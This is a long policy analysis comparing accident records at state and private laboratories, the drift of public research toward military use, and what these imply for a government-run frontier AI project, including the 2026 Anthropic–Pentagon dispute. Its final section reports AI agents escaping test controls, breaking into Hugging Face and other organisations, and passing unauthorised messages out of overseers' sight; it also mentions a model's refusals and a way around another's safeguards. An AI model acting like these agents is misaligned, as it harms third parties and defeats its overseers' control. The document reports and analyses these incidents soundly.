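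Official totals can miss deaths too. The Select Agent Program says that no laboratory worker has died from work with select agents in regulated laboratories since the program began in 2003. Manheim and Lewis count a University of Chicago researcher who died of plague in 2009. Both are right, because he was working with a weakened strain that the rules exempted.

The number of incidents is also a poor measure of harm. One entry is the H1N1 influenza that reappeared in 1977 and infected millions of people. Many scientists suspect it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial, because it closely resembled a strain from the 1950s, but nobody has established who was responsible. If the source was a state programme, that one accident would have done more harm than everything else on the list.

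A private company had an accident similar to the Army's anthrax shipments from Dugway. In 2004 and 2005 it included H2N2 influenza, the type that caused the 1957 pandemic, in test kits it was preparing for an American association of pathologists. The kits went to thousands of laboratories in many countries, far more than received the Dugway anthrax, though nobody is known to have caught the virus.

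*Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* summarises a more recent scoping review (a broad survey of published reports) that covers 2000 to 2021. The review found 309 laboratory infections and escapes involving 51 pathogens. Eight were fatal, and 69.3% involved procedural errors. The cases include escapes of the SARS virus from laboratories in Singapore, Taiwan and China soon after the 2003 epidemic. All of these laboratories were state institutions, but governments did much of the early work on SARS, so we would expect most of the accidents to happen in their laboratories.

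### Sixty criticality accidents

Los Alamos National Laboratory's catalogue of criticality accidents shows how much disclosure can change a comparison between countries. It describes 60 accidents up to 1999. Twenty-two happened in plants that processed nuclear material, where nobody intended to come near a chain reaction. The other 38 happened in research reactors and in experiments like Slotin's, where staff deliberately worked near that point.

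| Country | Processing plants | Reactors and experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union and Russia | 13 | 6 |
| United States | 7 | 26 |
| United Kingdom | 1 | 0 |
| Japan | 1 | 0 |
| Canada | 0 | 2 |
| Argentina, Belgium, France and Yugoslavia | 0 | 1 each |

The previous edition, from 1989, listed seven American accidents in processing plants, one British and no Soviet ones, although twelve had already happened in the Soviet Union. Russian and American specialists filled the gap in the 1990s by working through old notes and interviewing people who remembered the accidents.

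Governments owned or controlled the sites of 20 of the 22 processing accidents. The other two happened at private plants, in Rhode Island in 1964 and at Tokaimura in 1999. These two accidents caused three of the nine deaths, a high share, but nine deaths are too few to support a claim that private plants are more lethal. The catalogue also doesn't report how much material each plant handled, so accident rates can't be calculated for either kind of owner.

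The change over time is more informative. According to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Criticality Accidents in the Workplace* (2020), the last workplace criticality accident in the United States was in 1978, and the last reported anywhere was in 1999. The society attributes the improvement to common standards, better design, closer oversight and shared lessons. The US government owned its weapons plants throughout, so a change of owner can't have caused the improvement.

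### How the safer laboratory can look worse

Suppose two laboratories do the same kind and amount of work for ten years. The first has 200 minor accidents, and its staff report 10% of them. The second has 100, and its staff report 40%.

- First laboratory: 200 × 0.10 = 20 reports
- Second laboratory: 100 × 0.40 = 40 reports

The second laboratory has half as many accidents as the first but looks twice as dangerous, because outsiders see only the reported counts of 20 and 40. The ratio of reports is the ratio of accidents multiplied by the ratio of reporting rates, here ½ × 4 = 2. A regulator who relied on the reported counts would penalise the safer laboratory, and its staff might well start reporting less.

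One way to avoid this problem is to count only accidents that are hard to hide. Suppose the first laboratory can also expect two serious infections in the ten years, the second can expect one, and both report every infection. The safer laboratory now reports fewer on average, but the numbers are so small that chance can easily reverse the result. If infections occur independently (so that their number follows a Poisson distribution), the safer laboratory will have at least as many as the other about 39% of the time.

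Real registers have the same problem. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* cites 639 reports of releases to the CDC between 2004 and 2010, of which 11 involved infections. Eleven infections are too few for a useful comparison of five kinds of owner.

### Private failures and state successes

Well-documented cases can show what accident counts leave out, though people remember them because they went unusually badly or unusually well. Tokaimura and Bhopal were failures at privately run plants, while the US Navy's reactors and its submarine safety programme are regarded as state successes.

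In September 1999 three workers at JCO, a subsidiary of a Japanese mining company, were preparing a small order of uranium solution for a government research reactor. The licensed method used equipment whose shape made a chain reaction very unlikely. JCO had adopted a quicker method without telling the regulator, and the crew took a further shortcut by pouring the solution from buckets into a wide tank. They put in several times the permitted amount and set off a chain reaction that lasted about 20 hours. Two of the three workers died.

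The crew did not understand the danger, so the power to stop work would not have helped them. The agency that licensed the plant had treated a criticality accident there as practically impossible and rarely looked at how people worked. JCO had also been cutting jobs as customers turned to cheaper foreign suppliers. A government can find it easier to be strict with a company than with itself. After the accident, the Japanese government withdrew JCO's licence and a court convicted six of its employees, whereas the Soviet commission on the Nedelin disaster announced that it would punish nobody.

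The accident in Rhode Island was very similar. At a new plant owned by United Nuclear, workers found one cleaning step laborious because they had to shake small bottles by hand, and a supervisor let an operator use a large tank instead. The regulator had not approved any version of the step. Eight days later an operator mistook a bottle of concentrated uranium solution for a weak one and emptied it into the tank. He died 49 hours after the accident.

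The same weakness had already appeared in 1953 at Mayak, the state-run Soviet plutonium complex. Two operators moved solution between vessels, some of which were supposed to stay empty, and the receiving vessel foamed and grew hot. Neither man had been trained in criticality, and they decided not to report it. An investigation began two days later only because one of them fell ill. He eventually lost both legs. People at all three plants were working around the written rules, but Mayak had no outside licensing body that could have caught it.

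The Bhopal disaster happened at a pesticide factory rather than a laboratory, but it is strong evidence that private ownership does not make dangerous work safe. Union Carbide, an American company, owned just over half of the Indian firm that ran the plant, and Indian state institutions held some of the rest. On the night of 2 December 1984, water got into a tank of methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic chemical, and the gas spread over the city. The first official count was 2,259 deaths, and later estimates are several times higher.

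The plant was losing money, and its managers had cut staff and maintenance. The tank's refrigeration was off, and the equipment meant to neutralise or burn escaping gas was not working properly. Union Carbide blames sabotage by a worker, but the safety systems should have limited the harm even if that is right. The state had too few factory inspectors to challenge the company, and they lacked the expertise. Doctors struggled to find out what their patients had inhaled, as doctors in Sverdlovsk had, so commercial secrecy, like state secrecy, can leave victims without the right treatment.

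The US Navy reports more than 7,000 reactor-years without a reactor accident. Its reactor programme nonetheless has features that critics dislike in state projects: it is military and highly secret, and it grew up in a race with the Soviet Union. Naval Reactors, an office the Navy shares with the Department of Energy, controls the reactors from design to disposal. Its director serves an eight-year term, longer than most admirals stay in any post, and Congress has funded the office steadily for decades. The office trains and examines the operators, and can remove those who fall short.

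Because Naval Reactors belongs to the organisation it checks and publishes little, it is not an independent overseer in the sense used here. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission does not license the Navy's reactors, so outsiders largely have to rely on the Navy's own assurances that they are safe. But Naval Reactors does not command the ships, and it has less reason than a captain to worry about sailing on time.

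The Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, lets us compare accidents before and after it began. In April 1963 the nuclear submarine Thresher sank on a deep test dive, killing all 129 people aboard. Navy investigators thought a pipe joint had probably failed and flooded the engine room. The reactor then seems to have shut down, leaving the crew without the power to drive the submarine to the surface. Before the dive the shipyard had tested some of the joints, found about one in seven of those below standard, and left most of the others untested.

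By the end of that year the Navy had started SUBSAFE, under which a submarine can't dive to its full depth until its builders have produced records proving the quality of every part that keeps the sea out. The people who check those records do not report to the manager responsible for schedule and budget. Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat. Since then it has lost one, Scorpion in 1968, which had not received full certification.

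Submarine safety improved while the programme's ownership, secrecy and military mission stayed the same, so a state programme can evidently become much safer without giving up any of them. The Navy kept most of the Thresher inquiry secret for more than fifty years, but the lessons still reached the shipyards because the people who needed them had clearance. Better submarines and the retirement of old ones probably account for part of the improvement. The checks can also fail. A metallurgist at a private foundry falsified strength tests on steel castings for submarines for about thirty years, until 2017.

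### A shared site at Pirbright

At Pirbright in southern England, the government's Institute for Animal Health studied foot-and-mouth disease, which spreads rapidly among cattle, sheep and pigs. On the same site, the private company Merial grew the virus in large volumes to make vaccine. In August 2007 the disease appeared on a nearby farm, and tests showed that the strain was one that both organisations used. The disease eventually reached eight farms, though Manheim and Lewis record only four sites.

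Investigators concluded that the virus had most likely leaked from old drains that carried waste to a final treatment plant. Heavy rain had soaked the ground, and construction vehicles probably carried contaminated soil off the site. The investigators could not prove which laboratory the virus came from. Merial was the more likely source because it produced far more of the virus, but the institute was responsible for the drains.

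People at the institute, at Merial and in the environment and agriculture ministry had known for years that the drains needed work, but they could not agree on who should pay. The ministry licensed and inspected both laboratories and was also a major funder of the institute. It could have halted the work until someone repaired the pipes, but that would have interrupted research and vaccine production it wanted. No one faced a pressing deadline. The government later transferred inspections to the Health and Safety Executive, a separate regulator.

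Set side by side, the cases do not divide neatly by owner:

| Case | Owner | Check on the work | Power to stop it | Funding | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokaimura | Company | Licensing agency that rarely looked | Managers and crew, who did not see the danger | Shrinking business | One small order |
| Bhopal | Company, with state shareholders | Too few inspectors | Managers, who kept going with safety equipment out of use | Losses and cuts | None |
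| Pirbright | Public institute and company | Ministry that also funded the institute | The ministry, which did not use it | Dispute over repairs | None |
| Naval reactors | State | Separate office inside the government | That office | Steady | Cold War rivalry |
| Submarines after 1963 | State | Certifiers outside the project's management | Certifiers | Steady | Cold War rivalry |

Funding and independent oversight distinguish the good records from the bad ones better than ownership does. Deadline pressure distinguishes them least well, since the two programs with good records faced the most dangerous rival. But this is a small set of famous cases, and Dugway, which had an outside regulator, doesn't fit the pattern.

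### How far ownership matters, and how to find out

None of these figures shows that government laboratories have more accidents than private ones doing equally dangerous work. The Canadian rates are the best evidence that they do, but differences in work and reporting could explain most or all of the gap. The evidence that private laboratories do worse is no stronger. Ownership seems to matter more after an accident. Mayak could keep its accidents out of the international record for decades, while the Japanese public learned of Tokaimura the same day.

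Officials already have some of the data that could settle the question. Every release report to the Select Agent Program comes from an identifiable laboratory, so they could sort the 83 reports from registered organisations by owner. Federal laboratories hold about 30% of the approvals to handle select agents. If their staff had releases at the same rate as everyone else, they would account for about 25 of the 83 reports. At twice the rate, they would account for about 38. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large, so even one year's figures would be informative.

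The programme would still need to allow for differences in work, ideally by recording hours spent with each agent at each biosafety level. It would also need to estimate how many accidents go unreported. Regular blood tests for antibodies could help by revealing infections that nobody noticed or admitted. If one kind of laboratory had many infections for each exposure it reported, that would suggest its staff were failing to report some exposures.

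Another test would be to compare near misses at Los Alamos before and after its contractor changed in 2006 and 2018. The government owned the site throughout and much of the hazardous work continued, so the comparison would show whether the contractor made a difference, provided that the reporting rules stayed the same. To measure the effect of government ownership itself, researchers would need good records from before and after governments sold or took over laboratories.

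## How public research projects have moved toward military use

A laboratory's purpose can change even if its owner doesn't, and critics of state-run research say the change is usually toward military use. Their best examples are the American atomic bomb project and the civilian agency that inherited it. Any account of this drift also has to explain why CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, has stayed civilian for more than seventy years.

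### The Manhattan Project after Germany dropped out

In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard, who had pressed for the letter, feared what Hitler would do with one. University scientists under civilian committees did the early American research, and the Army took over in 1942. The government had paid for the work mainly because it might yield a weapon, so the Army's takeover was not military drift in the strict sense, but the reason for building the bomb did change.

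Germany's leaders decided against a full bomb programme in June 1942, partly because it would take too long to affect the war. The Americans did not know this until late 1944, when an intelligence team found papers in Strasbourg showing how little the Germans had done. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, resigned when he heard that Germany had given up. By his own account, he agreed not to tell his colleagues why.

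Senior officials had considered using the bomb against Japan much earlier. In May 1943 the committee overseeing the project discussed a first target and favoured the Japanese fleet at Truk, in the Pacific. Its members thought the Japanese were less likely than the Germans to learn anything from a bomb that failed to explode. At the time, many of the scientists believed they were working to deter Hitler.

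Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, later testified that the laboratory never pushed harder for speed than in the months after Germany surrendered in May 1945. Officials wanted a test before President Truman met Stalin at Potsdam, and the first bomb exploded in New Mexico the day before the conference opened in July. That month, seventy scientists signed a petition by the physicist Leo Szilard asking Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had first refused publicly announced surrender terms. The petition apparently never reached him.

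The work sped up after the threat that had persuaded many scientists to join had gone. The change of purpose wasn't obviously wrong, since the United States was still fighting Japan, and defenders of the bombing argue that it ended the war sooner and saved lives.

### The Atomic Energy Commission

After the war Congress argued over who should control atomic energy. The War Department backed a bill that would have let military officers run the programme, and many of the project's scientists lobbied against it. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 instead created an Atomic Energy Commission run by five civilians, which took over the bomb plants and laboratories in January 1947. The act also made nearly all information about nuclear weapons and materials secret from the moment anyone produced it, unless the commission chose to release it.

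The commission's scientific advisers, chaired by Oppenheimer, soon concluded that its main job was to supply weapons. He later said they had reached this view "with some melancholy". The United States had 13 warheads in 1947 and more than 18,000 in 1960. Weapons took priority over the commission's other work, which included developing power reactors, supplying radioactive materials for medicine and funding basic research.

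Civilian as well as military leaders moved the Atomic Energy Commission toward weapons work. In 1949, after the first Soviet atomic test, the commission's advisers opposed a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, and three of the five commissioners agreed with them. President Truman overruled them in January 1950, exercising civilian control as the law intended.

The commission is therefore only a partial example of drift, because it inherited bomb factories and was military from the start in everything but its management. The stronger lesson is that civilian control did little to change the factories' purpose.

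### Why CERN stayed civilian

Twelve European governments signed CERN's founding convention in 1953. It states that the organisation shall have "no concern with work for military requirements" and requires it to publish its results or make them generally available.

The way CERN works has made its promise to avoid military work easier to keep and easier for others to check. The written promise alone does not explain CERN's record, since Biopreparat developed germ weapons despite a treaty banning them.

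CERN's founders included NATO members, neutral Switzerland and Sweden, and communist Yugoslavia. They could hardly have agreed on whose armed forces to help. CERN now has about two dozen member states, each with one vote on its governing council, and the largest contributor pays only about a fifth of the budget. A government that wanted weapons research there would have to persuade the others, and some would probably leave. A secret project would also be very hard to staff, because thousands of visiting scientists use the laboratory and publish what they find.

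CERN has no weapons customer. Its high-energy experiments haven't offered armies much they could use, and member states that wanted bombs built them in national programmes. Britain tested its first bomb in 1952 and France in 1960. CERN didn't make its members more peaceful, and its example is less reassuring for a technology that armed forces badly want.

In one accident at CERN, in September 2008, a faulty electrical connection damaged the new Large Hadron Collider nine days after it started up. Several tonnes of helium escaped into the tunnel, but nobody was hurt. CERN published a first technical account within a month. When the machine restarted over a year later, managers ran it at about half its design energy until they could strengthen the connections, even though an American laboratory was searching for the same undiscovered particle. CERN risked losing prestige rather than a war,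 so it could be open and cautious in a way that would have been hard on Nedelin's launch pad.

### Who pays, who classifies, who sets the date

| | Manhattan Project | Atomic Energy Commission | CERN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The Army | Congress, largely for weapons | Member states, in proportion to national income |
| Who decides what is secret | The Army | The commission, under the 1946 act | The convention requires publication |
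| Who sets deadlines | Senior officials and the president | The president, with military advice | Its council and managers |
| Main rival | Germany, then Japan | The Soviet Union | Other physics laboratories |

Funders decide which work continues when money or staff run short. Officials who classify a project also control who can question its purpose, since people cannot object to a change they have not heard about. Under a military deadline, debating a project's aims means delaying it. In 1945, the Manhattan Project scientists who wanted that debate had only a few weeks for it.

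Beliefs about a rival can drive all of these shifts. In the late 1950s many American officials feared a "missile gap", a large Soviet lead in long-range missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear war plans at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the Air Force, later wrote that in 1961 the Soviet Union had only four such missiles and the United States had about forty. The Soviet leader had been bluffing. The estimates were highly classified, so few people outside the government could test them.

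Governments also underestimate rivals. American officials had expected the Soviet Union to take about a decade to build an atomic bomb, and it took four years. Outside checks on intelligence would help because overestimating a rival and underestimating one are both harmful.

### How military purpose weakened safety

In December 1949 operators at Hanford deliberately released radioactive iodine so that the military could practise detecting Soviet plutonium plants. They used fuel that was far more radioactive than usual and switched off filtering that would have caught much of the iodine. The release was hundreds of times larger than the one from the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. Nobody warned the people living downwind, and the government kept the release secret until 1986, so residents could not protect themselves or seek medical advice.

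Exemption from outside regulation caused harm more slowly. The Y-12 plant in Tennessee used large amounts of mercury in the 1950s and early 1960s while processing material for hydrogen bombs. In 1983, after a local newspaper requested the records, the Energy Department disclosed that the plant had lost or could not account for more than two million pounds of it. The department argued that atomic energy law exempted the site from federal hazardous-waste rules. A federal judge rejected that argument in 1984, more than twenty years after most of the losses.

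The commission also regulated the commercial reactors it was promoting, until Congress gave their regulation to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in the 1970s. The weapons plants stayed exempt from the new agency's oversight. Secrecy and exemption both remove the people most likely to notice when internal checks have stopped working, although the Navy's submarine safety programme shows that they don't make an accident inevitable.

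### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

AI companies fit the definition of military drift more closely than the Manhattan Project does, because they began outside government. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the US Defense Department in July 2025, according to Security Boulevard's *NSA Confirms Use of Anthropic's Mythos Despite Pentagon Blacklist* (2026). The company barred the use of its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use".

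Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to remove the limits. In his *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, he defended the surveillance limit by arguing that AI could assemble records of Americans' movements and web browsing, which the government can legally buy without a warrant, into a picture of anyone's life. He objected to autonomous weapons mainly because he considered current models too unreliable, though he gave no test results. He also wrote that officials had threatened to label the company a supply chain risk and to force it to remove the limits under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry.

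The government carried out the first threat. It also ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the order, called the government's record for these steps "slim". Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that she ruled in August that the designation violated the First Amendment because it was based on a desire to make a public example of the company.

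The department had made another designation under a different law, which the federal appeals court in Washington upheld in September by two votes to one. The law firm Steptoe explains the reasoning in *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The judges accepted that Claude, Anthropic's model, had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that a refusal during an operation could lead to deaths. The majority didn't think the law required hostile intent by the company, but the dissenting judge did. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), Anthropic had since fixed the refusals, and the government had dropped a claim that the company could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment.

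The ruling may not last. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed similar pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

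Anthropic and the Pentagon disagree about what the company refused. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never objected to any particular military operation, but the appeals court's opinion describes a dispute over whether the contract barred the use of Claude in an operation then under way overseas. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, says the company's terms rule out weapons development and battlefield management, which goes well beyond the two limits Amodei described.

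### Mythos and the National Security Agency

In April 2026, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, was using Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had restricted to about 40 organisations because of its hacking ability. The report relied on two unnamed sources, one of whom said that others in the department were using it too. At the time, the department was arguing in court that Anthropic's products endangered national security.

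By June, reports covered offensive as well as defensive uses of Anthropic's Mythos model. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic had placed about six engineers at the NSA to adapt the model, which could help the agency break into Chinese or Iranian networks. Curry (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning*, cautions that nobody has established whether live operations used the model.

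The department's later statements leave the position unclear. By October a spokesperson had told MeriTalk that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products (*DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*). On 20 November Michael said only that the department was not using Claude for "war activities", for its supply chain or for the tasks Anthropic refuses. Neither statement mentions the NSA.

If the reports are right, they are consistent with Anthropic's stated limits, since Amodei had listed cyber operations among the uses he supported. Anthropic was founded to build AI safely, and it had accepted a good deal of military work before it refused anything.

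### The Energy Department's programme and the new White House bodies

The government is also building its own AI programme. In November 2025 President Trump signed an order creating the Genesis Mission. *Trump Signs EO Establishing Genesis Mission to Bolster AI Use* (Collins, 2025) describes it as a national effort to speed up scientific discovery. The Energy Department runs the mission, using its laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data. The order compares the mission's urgency to that of the Manhattan Project and includes national security among its aims.

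Nobody has shown that Genesis has shifted from science toward weapons, and the programme is too new to have much of a record. But it is run by the US Department of Energy, which also makes the country's nuclear warheads, and three of the department's 17 laboratories design them. A manager could move staff or computing time to military work without changing the programme's name or owner. To detect such a shift, outsiders would need to see how much computing time each purpose receives and whether civilian results still reach journals.

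In October 2026 Trump set up a "Super Intelligence Force", using the term he prefers for AI, and chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists Michael among the force's members, along with the heads of the consumer-protection agency and the federal personnel office. The force reports to Trump and his chief of staff. It is neither a military command nor an independent overseer, though Trump said it would consult consumers and religious groups.

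Some of the new work is mainly protective. A June White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets up a clearinghouse where the government and industry find and fix software flaws. In November the Justice Department created a task force to protect American AI from foreign states and fraud, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

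### What public ownership would change

Governments already have much of the influence that an owner would have. A June memorandum on military AI calls for faster adoption, and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) about it says that eight leading companies agreed in May to put their systems on the department's classified networks. Amodei wrote that the department would sign only with companies that accepted any lawful use, so if it kept to that condition, all eight accepted it. The Cairo Review describes how the government, which owned neither Anthropic nor its Fable 5 model, temporarily restricted access to the model after officials heard of a way around its safeguards.

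In these cases public ownership would mostly formalize existing influence, but it would also take away a company's ability to refuse. Anthropic could afford to turn down a $200 million contract because it had other customers, and Michael's interviewer put its value at almost $2 trillion when it went public in November. It could also sue, which put much of the dispute into public court papers. The head of a government laboratory who refused an order could resign, as Rotblat did, but the laboratory would carry on. The three commissioners who opposed the hydrogen bomb could not sue Truman over it.

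The refusal limited military AI less than it might seem, because other suppliers were available. Freedom Bunker, citing CNBC, reports that the Pentagon used Anthropic's own models in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed. Private ownership makes a public refusal possible but doesn't guarantee one, because a company can abandon its limits when its owners or finances change.

Military dependence could also affect safety whoever owns the developer. The June memorandum directs agencies to ensure that nobody can, without prior approval, disable, degrade or modify an AI system that troops depend on. The rule protects soldiers from a supplier switching off a system during an operation. It could also delay the developer's repair of a dangerous fault, unless officials approved urgent fixes quickly.

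### Who should decide on military use

Supporters of the government's position say elected leaders, not company executives, should decide how the armed forces use a lawful tool. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that the appeals court's majority gave that decision to the president and the secretary of war. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to a supplier that takes on critical work while keeping control over lawful uses, because commanders can't make plans that depend on a tool that may refuse.

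This is a strong argument about authority. Nobody elected Amodei, and he repeated in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) that operational decisions belong to the military. Voters can remove a president whose use of AI they dislike. It would also be an odd democracy if each supplier decided which of the country's lawful policies to support, and some suppliers would have worse judgment than its politicians.

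One reply is that the authority to use a system does not make it safe or ensure that the law covers what it can do. Truman had the authority to order the hydrogen bomb, but his election gave people downwind of Hanford no chance to object to a radioactive release they had never heard of. "Any lawful use" also depends on laws that Congress mostly wrote before anyone could analyse millions of people's records at once. George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026) presents Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in procurement law, as an expert on how Pentagon contracts with technology companies increasingly set the rules for military AI in place of legislation. Voters have less say over contracts negotiated by officials than over laws debated in public.

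The disagreement exists partly because Congress has not written limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons into law. If it did, "any lawful use" would cover less, and Anthropic would have less reason to insist on its own terms.

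## Whether the record counts against a state-run frontier AI project

People who debate whether the US government should take charge of frontier AI argue about wealth, democratic control, innovation and the danger of provoking China, but they rarely cite the government's laboratory accidents. The accident record is hard to apply to those arguments because AI companies also had serious accidents in 2026.

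### Who wants a government project, and who doesn't

In "The Project", part IV of *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted a government AI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected the leading companies to merge, more or less voluntarily, and a few hundred core researchers to move to a secure site. The government would not need to own the project, since the companies could serve the Pentagon as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do. He expected AI to be a decisive weapon and argued that no chief executive should command it, and that a start-up could not stop China from stealing its models.

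He did not assume the government would do the job well. He recalled that officials gave the physicist Enrico Fermi only $6,000 for early atomic research and then ignored a British report on the bomb for months. He noted that even the vice president had not known about the Manhattan Project, and suggested that the Senate confirm the new project's key officials. But he thought leaving the work to start-ups was closer to "praying for the best".

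The companies have not merged, but the state has gained influence in other ways. *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026) counts shareholdings, contracts and export controls as nationalisation, and concludes that it has already begun. Dolan, in *Automatic for the people?*, notes that President Trump and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders are both open to public stakes in AI companies. According to Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*, even OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that it might be better if the government built AGI, though he thought it unlikely.

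Schneier and Sanders want public ownership for different reasons from Aschenbrenner's. They call the pursuit of AGI fanciful, and they blame the market for turning two companies founded on safety into ordinary corporations. They propose that if investors give up on OpenAI and Anthropic, the government should split each company in two. Public managers would run the research side, "akin to national labs", and the data centres would operate like water or electricity utilities. They expect stricter oversight from Congress than from venture capitalists. They also cite a long record of success at such institutions in spaceflight, telecommunications and nuclear power, but don't mention the accidents in spaceflight and nuclear power.

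Two months earlier, in June, the same pair had warned about governments holding shares in AI companies. In *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, Sanders and Schneier (2026) argued that a government that gains when a company grows has a reason to relax the rules on it. They pointed to Norway, whose oil investments have held back its climate policy, and preferred a publicly run model that would compete with private ones. Their warning also applies to national laboratories, even without a profit motive. The Energy Department needs warheads from the laboratories whose safety it regulates, and it tolerated years of critical reports on Los Alamos.

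Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) begins with a draft bill that Anthropic supports. By his account, the bill would let regulators block a model only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage. He takes this as proof that the industry's owners can't be trusted to decide how much harm is acceptable. In a later introduction to the column, he calls ownership a question of sovereignty and says the government should use the Defense Production Act to seize the companies. He also objects to the industry's growing place in what he calls the "Security State". But the act gives its powers to the president, and by Amodei's account the Pentagon had already threatened to use it against Anthropic's limits on military work.

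Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute opposes every form of state ownership of AI companies, from full ownership to minority shareholdings. He argues that markets discover what works by trying many things, whereas officials would have to pick which firms and technical approaches to support. He would rather tax AI companies or regulate them under general rules. His point about variety has some bearing on accidents, because one laboratory can catch another's mistake, as Livermore did when it found live anthrax in the CDC's samples in 2006. But rivals lose that benefit if they hide their accidents from each other.

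*Superintelligence Strategy* argues against a Manhattan Project for AI on the grounds that other powers would sabotage one country's project before letting it take a permanent lead. The paper is by Dan Hendrycks, who runs an AI safety organisation, Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. Nolan (2025) summarises it in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a ‘Manhattan Project’*. The three call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Their objection would stand even if government laboratories had a perfect safety record. It also applies to a private company with a large enough lead, although a state project would look more like a weapon. Expecting sabotage would also give a project another reason to hide its faults.

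Among these writers, Aschenbrenner says the most about accidents with AI itself, because he fears that people could lose control of it. Thierer, Ackerman and *Superintelligence Strategy* argue on other grounds. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, make accident prevention one task of the public programme they favour, mainly because accidents destroy trust. They propose the Apollo Moon programme as the model because it was civilian and open.

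### The companies' accidents in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several AI agents, models that can act on computer systems as well as answer questions. It had meant to keep them off the internet, but according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around those controls, compromised parts of its research systems and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the tests, and it traced most of the behaviour to a model it had never released.

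The public at first heard that one or two OpenAI agents had attacked Hugging Face. An outside review found that about 700 had done so over six days, and that some 1,200 had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The attacking agents were trying to get past a common hacking test, not to harm Hugging Face.

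*OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (Forlini, 2026) relays an account of a conference talk in which two OpenAI employees traced the trouble to 7 May, more than two months before the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company both missed and failed to act on signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. Better monitoring would help with missed signs but not necessarily with failure to act, since Los Alamos had plenty of warnings about its plutonium work and still let the problems continue.

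OpenAI concluded that alignment (making a model pursue the goals its developers intend) had failed as much as security had, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*.

OpenAI was also slow to recognise its own part in the attack. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reports that the company asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials, found that Hugging Face had already done so, and only then learned that its agents were responsible. The victim noticed the problem before the source did, as with the CDC's flu sample and Dugway's anthrax.

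Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured security tests, the earliest in April. Australia heard about a breach of its Medicare portal only after a delay.

Several pauses followed. In August OpenAI said it had stopped part of its training for two weeks, and it delayed its largest planned run until the 28th. Anthropic halted outside cyber evaluations and suspended some higher-risk training for several weeks. In September an OpenAI agent got past another network restriction during training. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training of its most capable models and any use of them with tools.

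### How the public found out, and who stopped the work

| Accident | How the public found out | Who investigated | Who stopped the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-16 explosion, 1960 | Official account after 28 years | Secret commission of senior officials | The government, for about three months |
| Sverdlovsk leak, 1979 | Yeltsin's admission after 13 years | Foreign and Russian scientists, years later | No outside body could |
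| Contaminated flu sample, 2014 | CDC report, about seven weeks after its staff knew | The CDC, then outside experts | The CDC, by banning shipments |
| Containment failures at Fort Detrick, 2019 | From the Army institute, after its closure | CDC inspectors | The CDC, from outside the Army |
| Break-in at Hugging Face, 2026 | From Hugging Face within days, with OpenAI's full report about six weeks after the attack | OpenAI, and two research groups it invited | OpenAI |

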